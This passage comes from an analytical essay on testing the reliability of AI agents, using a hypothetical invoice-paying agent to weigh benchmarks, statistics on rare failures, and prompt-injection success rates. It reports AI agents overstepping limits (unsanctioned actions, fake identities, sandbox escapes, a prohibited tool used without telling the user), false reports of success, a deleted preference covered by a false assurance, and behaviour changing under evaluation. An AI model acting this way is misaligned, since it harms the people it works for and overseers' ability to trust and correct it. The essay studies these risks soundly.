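The figures for recent models are much higher and much less certain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model fails to place it on the curve, and few of its tasks are still hard enough. It also has to check that successes are genuine. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

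METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but they did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

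The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph which demands only 50% success doesn't address reliability. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That may be right about how fast the horizons grow, but a company needs to know how long a task its agent can handle at the success rate it requires. For the invoice agent, that rate is 98.6%. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two horizons to that rate gives a task length of about 45 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives nearly three minutes. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, so the company can't get its answer from the chart.

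METR's tasks also differ from office work. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Mistakes have serious consequences in very few of METR's tasks, as METR acknowledges in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent that pays invoices can't always undo a mistake, so a good score on tasks where mistakes matter less is weaker evidence that it will be reliable.

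Data from real use point to shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison isn't exact, because an expert who knows the work can be several times faster than the people METR timed, so the same task would count as shorter. Even so, the gap is a good reason for a company to test an agent on the company's own tasks.

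### Testing the invoice agent

A trial for the invoice company could go as follows:

1. Define success before the first run, including whether a correct payment that arrives two days late counts.
2. Draw 200 invoices at random from the past year, and test a separate group of awkward ones, such as disputed bills.
3. Run each invoice five times on a copy of the payment system that can't move money.
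4. Repeat the runs with reworded emails, rearranged invoice layouts and tools that sometimes fail.
5. Record what each failure would have cost in dollars.
6. Have the agent state its confidence before each payment.

A thousand different invoices would give a more precise average than 200 invoices run five times each, because runs of the same invoice tend to end the same way. But the company needs repeats to learn which invoices the agent handles every time, sometimes or never. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks in the same way. The company should leave the group of awkward invoices out of the average, since they are rarer in practice than in the trial.

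Rabanser and colleagues count retrying as robust behavior when a tool doesn't respond. But if the bank has made a payment and its confirmation never arrives, an agent that retries pays the supplier twice. The trial should include this case.

Dollar amounts are also better than a short severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts four times as much as the mildest. In the company's figures, a runaway batch costs $40,000 and a small error $60, more than 600 times as much. On the 0.25-to-1 scale, small errors at 1 in 100 would far outweigh runaway batches at 1 in 50,000, even though the batches add more to the expected harm in dollars.

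The agent's stated confidence is useful if it helps the company choose which payments to send to the clerk. Suppose the agent has prepared a payment, a small error would cost $60, a correct payment would save $4, and handing the case to the clerk would waste the $1 fee. By the formula for refusing a prepared payment, the company should accept the payment only if its chance of success exceeds 59/64, or about 92%. If the agent is well calibrated, the company can send any payment with a stated confidence below 92% to the clerk.

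A badly calibrated agent can still be useful if it is less confident when it is about to fail, because the company can use the trial to find the right cut-off. Suppose the clerk takes the 500 of 10,000 invoices on which the agent is least confident. If they include 60 of the 100 small errors, the company saves $59 on each of those and loses $5 on each of the other 440, a net gain of $1,340. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 500 will include only about 5 errors, and the company will lose about $2,180 by sending them to the clerk. In that case it should choose the clerk's cases in some other way, such as by payment size.

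## Showing that severe failures are rare enough

A trial of 200 invoices probably won't include a payment to a wrong account, let alone a runaway batch. The company then has to decide how much it can conclude from a trial without these failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has paid n invoices without a severe failure. If each payment fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still compatible with the record, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would have given the clean run a 5% chance:

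- Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
- Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule means that a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand.

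The table applies the rule to the two severe failures' break-even rates, at which the company's net gain of $1.06 per invoice disappears.

| Way of failing | Break-even rate | Clean invoices needed | Time at 10,000 a year | Chance of a clean run at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a wrong account | 1 in 1,170 | About 3,500 | 4 months | 17% |
| Runaway batch | 1 in 21,500 | About 64,500 | 6½ years | 28% |

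Even a company with 1,000 invoices a month would need over five years to rule out the second rate. After one year without a severe failure, the invoice company could rule out only rates above 1 in 3,300. At that rate, runaway batches alone would cost it $12 per invoice.

The last column also shows that even an agent exactly as good as the company hopes would probably have a severe failure before the test ended. The agent could still pass after one failure, but the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, so the company would need to test it on about 5,500 invoices for wrong accounts and 102,000 for runaway batches.

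### Earlier results on software and cars

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever establish such a figure for software. They found that for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another t:

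t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for the same number again without one is one half. A thousand failure-free hours of testing therefore justify even odds of another thousand, and justifying even odds of a billion would take a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

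In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

They allow one exception that matters for invoices. If a system handles few inputs in real use and each test is quick, testers can simulate years of use in a short time. With tests lasting a tenth of a second, testing that would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second would take 16 days for one that receives one input a month. The invoice company could likewise run 64,500 test invoices on many copies of the agent at once. At $1 per invoice, the agent's fees would total $64,500, about six years' expected net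 gain, not counting the cost of checking the results.

Self-driving cars pose the same problem. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it.

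Crashes are much easier to test for than deaths because they are more common. Reported crashes occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough, and the same fleet could drive that far in a month.

Kalra and Paddock also mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. By that standard, the company would need about 14,900 invoices instead of 64,500, but an agent exactly at the break-even rate would pass half the time.

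### How engineers go beyond testing

Aviation and nuclear engineers still have to approve systems whose reliability targets they can't test. The avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no failure probability for software, because no available method could support one. It calls for good development practice and documentation instead, but Littlewood and Strigini think these fall far short of the assurance needed. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify the software.

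Under British nuclear guidelines, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism. If that mechanism also fails once in 10,000 demands, and the two fail independently, both fail on the same demand only once in 100 million.

Independence is hard to establish, however. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, wrong answers would outvote the correct one about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some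 inputs being hard for everyone. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still reports clear evidence that separate versions bring some gain in reliability over a single version.

The other main source of confidence is the design itself. Engineers can keep it simple, change a trusted design only a little at a time, and put the safety functions in small separate parts that someone can analyse. A language model has few of these advantages, though the software around it can have more:

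| Method | How it adds confidence | What the invoice company has |
|---|---|---|
| Design argument | An inspector can follow why each part behaves as it should | Nothing comparable for the model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. The payment software can have one |
| Small changes to a trusted design | Most of the old record still applies | Little, because retraining can change behaviour on any task |
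| Redundancy | A second part catches the first one's failures | Some, if the second part fails on different invoices |
| Bounded components | A part can do only limited damage, whatever it does | None in the model, but ordinary software can block or limit its payments |

The last row lets the company cap the damage instead of proving the failure rate.

### What a clean record assumes

The rule of three assumes that every invoice is an independent trial, but twelve monthly bills from the same supplier are closer to one trial repeated twelve times. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a test of agents that operate computer-aided design software. In 22 of 156 attempts, or 14.1%, an agent reported success on a job it had got wrong. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be 9.5% to 20.4%. Allowing for repeated attempts at the same tasks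 widens it to between 5.8% and 24.4%, so the 156 attempts gave about as much information as 54 independent ones. At the same ratio, the company would need nearly 190,000 clean invoices to rule out a break-even rate of runaway batches.

Those wrong reports of success also make failures harder to count, because the company can count only the ones it notices. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). If the company would notice only half of its wrong-account payments, it would need about 7,000 apparently clean invoices instead of 3,500. It should check payments against bank statements and suppliers' records, since the agent's log may contain the same error as the payment.

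A record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of failures in one agent system in regular use. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they blocked 87% from happening again. The longest-lasting failures occurred at the connections between simple parts that were each correct on their own. This is one system, but the invoice company could easily have the same problem. If a supplier moves to a portal that sends every bill twice, last year's invoices will not have tested the agent on that.

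**Updates.** Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much this can reduce a program's reliability. Replacing the language model is a much larger change than a fix. For each developer, the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came out about five months apart on average. In that time the company pays about 4,200 invoices, which is enough to rule out the break-even rate for wrong-account payments but less than 7% of the number needed to do the same for runaway batches. The company can keep an old model longer, but only while the vendor still offers it.

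**Correlated failures.** A second model could check every payment before it goes out. Suppose the agent picks a wrong account once in 2,000 invoices and the checker misses one mistake in 100. If they fail independently, a wrong payment gets through once in 200,000 invoices. If the checker instead misses half of the agent's mistakes because the same invoices confuse both, one gets through every 4,000. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that language models judging agents' work tended to accept confident wording, or long and complicated sequences of actions, as evidence that the task was done, which is a reason to expect some overlap. A rule that rejects any account number not on file would probably fail on different invoices than the agent does.

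**Uneven damage.** Even a company that knew the rate of runaway batches could be badly wrong about their average cost. The company has used a figure of $40,000, but some batches would cost far more than others. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few huge ones make up much of the total. Suppose no batch costs less than $10,000, and the chance of one costing more than x dollars is (10,000/x)^α. A smaller α makes huge losses more common. If α is above 1, the average cost is $10,000 × α/(α − 1).

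| α | Median batch | Average batch | Net gain per invoice at 1 batch in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | $16,800 | $40,000 | $1.06 |
| 1.1 | $18,800 | $110,000 | −$0.34 |

The agent is worth using in the first row but not in the second, yet typical batches cost almost the same in both, so a company that had seen only three or four batches couldn't tell which row applied to it. When α is 1 or less, the average cost is limited only by the money the agent can reach.

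**Recognising the test.** An agent may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Made-up supplier names or a bank that never moves money could reveal the trial. If the agent recognises 90% of the test invoices and handles those with special care, only 350 of 3,500 clean invoices show how it normally behaves, which is too few to rule out severe failure rates below about 1 in 117. If it recognises all of them, a longer trial won't help. Training may simply have rewarded care in situations that look like tests, so the agent need not intend to deceive anyone. The company can replay real invoices to make the trial harder to recognise. It can also compare the rate of small errors in the trial with the rate in live use, where it should see about 100 a year. If small errors are much more common in live use, the company shouldn't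 rely on the trial's clean record on severe failures either.

### Near misses and pooled records

The rule of three uses very little of the available information, because it counts an invoice the agent almost paid twice as a success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to predict failures that have not happened. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way. This probability can be small but above zero even if every response so far has been harmless. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extend it to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

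When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. That accuracy could be very useful to a developer deciding whether a model needs more work, but it is too coarse for the invoice company, whose gain disappears if runaway batches are 2.3 times as common as it assumed. The method also requires test queries that resemble those in real use. Still, the company could use it to find which of its test invoices come closest to causing a disaster.

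Researchers can also make failures more common on purpose and then correct for it. Suppose they alter a model so that a certain failure becomes a thousand times as likely. If the altered model fails in 50 of 500 runs, or 10%, they divide that rate by a thousand and estimate that the original fails in 1 of 10,000. Running the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no failures. In practice the correction differs from run to run, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples.

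A serious weakness of this technique, called importance sampling, is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. The estimate can then collapse, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead keep the original model, pause it partway through its outputs, and use more of their budget to continue those that seem to be heading towards a failure. These methods help with failures that come from an unlucky draw, but a company still has to think of the kind of invoice that would cause trouble.

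Companies could also pool their records. Sixty-five companies that each paid 1,000 invoices a month could together record 65,000 clean invoices in a month, before the vendor had time to replace the model. Pooling would be most useful if the companies ran the same version with similar permissions and reported failures honestly. But they couldn't use a clean month to predict a faulty update that affects all 65 at once. Pooling incident reports has a more certain benefit. *When Errors Become Narratives* found that checks written after an incident usually stopped it from recurring, so a report of one company's runaway batch could help the other 64 prevent the same failure.

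### How much prior knowledge helps

The company also knows things about the agent before the trial starts, and Bayesian statistics lets it combine that knowledge with the results. Littlewood and Strigini use a form of this in which a prior opinion works like an imaginary record of a failures in b trials. After n clean trials, the expected failure rate is

a / (b + n)

Coleman's condition depends on the expected rate, because expected harm rises in proportion to it. The table sets *a* at one runaway batch and compares three prior opinions.

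| Opinion before the trial | Imaginary record | Expected rate after 10,000 clean invoices | Net gain per invoice | Clean invoices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No invoices | 1 in 10,000 | −$2.14 | 21,500 |
| Based on other companies' records | 1 batch in 15,000 invoices | 1 in 25,000 | $0.26 | 6,500 |
| The company's own guess | 1 batch in 50,000 invoices | 1 in 60,000 | $1.19 | 0 |

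Even the company with no prior opinion needs only a third of the 64,500 invoices, because it requires a positive expected gain rather than 95% confidence. In the second row, the other companies' records and the clean year together justify using the agent, though neither would on its own.

In the third row, the company already believed the agent was safe enough to use without a trial, and the clean year makes it only a little more confident. Littlewood and Strigini found the same reliance on prior belief with software. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes after a thousand clean hours that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

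A vendor's good history is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If all ten of a vendor's earlier agents met a reliability target and nothing else is known, another formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the eleventh will meet it. The formula assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

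The company can guard against assuming too much by committing only to what it can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) develops methods that consider a set of prior opinions and use the worst result. Suppose the company can defend a 90% chance that runaway batches are no more common than 1 in 50,000, and nothing else. Before the trial, the other 10% could be the chance that the agent fails every day, so the company can't justify using it. After 10,000 clean invoices, an agent that bad is no longer plausible. The least favourable prior opinion consistent with the 90% claim now gives an expected rate of about 1 in 42,000, well below the break-even rate of 1 in 21,500.

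A modest trial can therefore be enough if the 90% has good support, such as records from other customers who use the same version for similar work. The company can't base the 90% on its own 10,000 clean invoices, because that would count them twice.

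## Failures caused by attackers, sellers or the agent's own aims

In its estimates so far, the company has assumed that each kind of failure happens at some rate, however hard that rate is to measure. That assumption is less reasonable for fraud than for accidents, because a fraudster chooses which invoice to send and can try another if that one doesn't work.

### Attackers who choose and retry

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. An agent that pays invoices is exposed to it because anyone can send the company an invoice.

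An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The number of fraud attempts depends on how much a fraudster could gain. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, an attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the amount stolen is greater than the cost of the attempt. Suppose a fake invoice costs $5 to prepare. If the agent can pay at most $3,000, fraud is profitable when more than 1 attempt in 600 succeeds. If the company raises the limit to $40,000, fraud is profitable when more than 1 attempt in 8,000 succeeds. Raising the limit could therefore lead to more attacks, even if the agent is no easier to fool.

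A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures come from attackers than when they occur at random. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. If these had been random trials, the rule of three would rule out failure rates above 1 in 2,000. But the next attacker may use a trick that none of the 6,000 attempts included. Willison thinks such attacks have become much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

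Thousands of successful test attacks may use only a few different techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a university study in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where it was known to be weak. At worst, the attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other version in 11. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools repeatedly rewording one successful trick. The test was small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. A vendor that reports testing its agent against thousands of attacks should therefore also say how many techniques those attacks covered.

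### Measured success rates

The best recent figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reported them in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In the benchmark's 28 scenarios, an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, including unintended payments. Gray Swan and its partners selected the 1,130 attacks from a public competition, keeping those that worked well across several models.

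The table adds older results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. They come from different tests, so they show the effect of retrying more reliably than progress between models. The last column shows what the result would be if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
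|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Retrying helps the attacker a great deal, but less than it would if attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much weaker than others. In another of Anthropic's tests, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a screen. They succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. Every success was in the same scenario, where their success rate was about 7.5%. An attacker who knew which scenario was weak could target only that one, so the average would greatly understate the risk.

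On coding tasks, 0.56% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The other 27 aren't necessarily safe, since 200 failed attacks rule out only success rates above 1.5%.

Anthropic says these tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Tests with ready-made attacks can understate the risk. In the university study, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with the researchers' own defence, while attackers who rewrote their instructions about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

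OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads, are similar to Gray Swan's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of these attacks worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% of attacks that a user typed in directly. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a robustness figure for the newer GPT-6 Sol that implies a success rate of about 2.9%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test.

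Safeguards around the model can lower the rate further. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about this result but notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browsing agent meets, the rule of three would imply that up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* also says that no detector catches every attempt. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, though it has a commercial interest in finding such attacks.

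The number of attacks a company should expect is harder to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or a related attack appeared in 22% of the AI agent connectors that Ox flagged as suspicious. This shows that people attempt such attacks outside tests, but not how many a particular company will face.

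The invoice company can still work out how many attempts a year would eliminate its net gain of $10,600 a year. That gain would cover about three and a half more thefts of $3,000, which would take nearly 1,800 attempts at a success rate of 0.2%, but only about 110 at 3.1%. If the fraudster could steal $40,000 each time, it would take about 130 attempts at 0.2% and nine at 3.1%.

### Agents that also serve their seller

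A vendor builds the agent, so it can profit at the company's expense without hacking anything. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) calls many online services "double agents" because they appear to work for their users but secretly also work for the companies that own them. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't easily tell whether it is the best deal or the hotel paid the AI company a kickback. He expects AI to make the problem worse because people will talk to these systems as they would to a friend, tell them more, and sometimes have no real alternative.

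Divided loyalty may not show up in the success rate. Suppose the invoice agent can choose between two payment services, and one costs the company $1.20 more per invoice and pays the agent's vendor a $1 commission. If the agent always picks that one, it still pays every supplier as correctly as before, but the company goes from a net gain of $1.06 per invoice to a net loss of 14 cents. On a $3,000 invoice, the extra cost is only 0.04% of the payment, so nobody may notice. The company can catch this by including cost in its definition of success and comparing a sample of the agent's choices with the cheapest option available.

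Schneier makes a good case that sellers have this incentive, but he doesn't measure how often they act on it. A dispute from November 2026 is some evidence that an agent departed from its customer's wishes, though not for a kickback. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the matchmaking company Keeper accused Claude of discarding members' skin-tone preferences.

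Keeper says its machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and that Claude agreed. Claude's helper agents then labelled ethnicity and skin tone as protected and set them aside. A review agent advised leaving the decision to a person, but another agent deleted the preferences anyway. Claude later drafted a message assuring the lead that every preference was included. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

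Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages customers' work, and the evidence for intent is weak. Keeper's chief executive had asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and Neon also summarised the logs. Several agents may have lost track of an instruction. Training may also have made Claude more cautious about ethnicity than its customer wanted. If Keeper's account is accurate, the false assurance is worrying under either explanation, because the lead could have reversed the change if they had known about it.

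### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do harm while pursuing its assigned task if it goes beyond what its principal would allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

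| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

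Mythos 5 acted beyond its authority in about 21% of its runs, but this isn't an estimate for ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

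AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. As far as it can tell, they were trying to solve the challenge it had set. Their behaviour does not fit neatly under betrayal in the narrow sense, because they pursued their principal's aim by means the principal would have forbidden. An invoice agent would do something similar if it was told to clear all overdue bills by Friday and bypassed the manager's approval because she was on holiday.

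AI developers have reported similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

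In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had reached data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic says these had minimal real-world impact. By then, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the uncertainty that the earlier disclosures created.

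**Ordinary use.** Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of its models, which is closer to how a company would use an agent than AISI's test is. It found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). In one case, the model fetched a web page with a tool its instructions prohibited, after reasoning that the rule would be absurd if it applied, and didn't tell the user.

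The rate per task can be higher than the rate per completion. If handling an invoice took ten completions, an attempt in 0.01% of completions could mean one attempt per 1,000 invoices, or ten a year for the invoice company. Many might be harmless, but the company would need to know which restrictions the agent was trying to get around.

Anthropic's later models did much better than earlier ones in two tests that offered them a way out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what an agent can reach. The first column of figures below comes from a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them impossible to solve without leaving the sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The second comes from a test called Siren, as reported in Exame's *A Anthropic tentou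 fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

| Model | Used resources outside the sandbox | Unauthorised use in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Neither test measures how often this happens in everyday work. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Part of the improvement could therefore come from recognising the test. Exame reports that stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to leave the sandbox, so some violations probably result from unclear instructions.

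### What keeps people honest

People often honour trust even when they could gain by abusing it. Schneier names four reasons: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technology that limits what people can do. Economists can explain part of this behaviour without assuming morals if they model the trust game as repeated.

As before, Adam gets 30 points if he shares with Eve, 60 if he keeps everything, and none if she doesn't trust him. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ (delta), and that Eve trusts Adam until he keeps everything, then never again. If he always shares, he can expect 30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1 − δ) points. If he keeps everything, he gets 60 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when δ is at least one half.

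More generally, let R be his payoff per round from honouring trust, T his payoff from abusing it, and N his payoff per round once nobody trusts him. He does at least as well by honouring trust when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δN/(1 − δ)

- Multiply both sides by 1 − δ: R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δN.
- Collect the terms in δ: δ(T − N) ≥ T − R.
- Divide by T − N, which is positive: δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − N).

The required δ rises with the temptation to cheat and falls as the consequences for known cheats get worse. It must also be uncertain which round is the last. If both players know, Adam will cheat in that round, so Eve won't trust him then. He then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out trust in every earlier round.

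So far we have assumed that Eve notices every abuse. If she catches each one only with probability d, Adam can keep cheating until she does, for an expected total of 60/(1 − δ(1 − d)). When δ is 0.9, sharing is worth 300 points, while cheating is worth about 316 if she catches one abuse in ten and about 214 if she catches one in five. If she catches one in ten, a fine of more than 30 points each time she catches him would make sharing the better choice.

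This helps the company judge its vendor. Suppose the vendor makes an honest profit of 50 cents per invoice and could add the $1 commission by steering payments. If the company would notice at once and cancel, honesty pays when an honest vendor has at least a two-thirds chance of keeping the contract each month. If that chance is 99% but the company might not notice, the vendor earns more by steering unless the company has at least a 2% chance of catching it each month. So even a vendor with a long contract can have a reason to cheat if nobody compares prices.

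The condition does not protect against a fraudster who uses a new name for every invoice, because his δ is close to zero and he has no reputation to lose.

It is unclear how much of the condition applies to a model. The invoice agent has no job to lose, and even if it had a reputation, the vendor could replace it with a new model next month. Training may partly substitute for the incentives that people have. If a developer penalises cheating during training, the finished model may behave honestly without weighing consequences.

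Developers have future sales and a reputation to protect, and courts can hold them liable. Schneier wants the law to regulate the people and corporations behind AI rather than the AI itself, since he thinks a human is always responsible for what it does. Developers sometimes delay work for safety. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Its shares rose 8% around the announcement, which is some evidence that investors don't always react badly to caution. Still, one customer's lost $3,000 is a weak incentive for a developer of that size, unless many customers find the same fault or a court adds a penalty.

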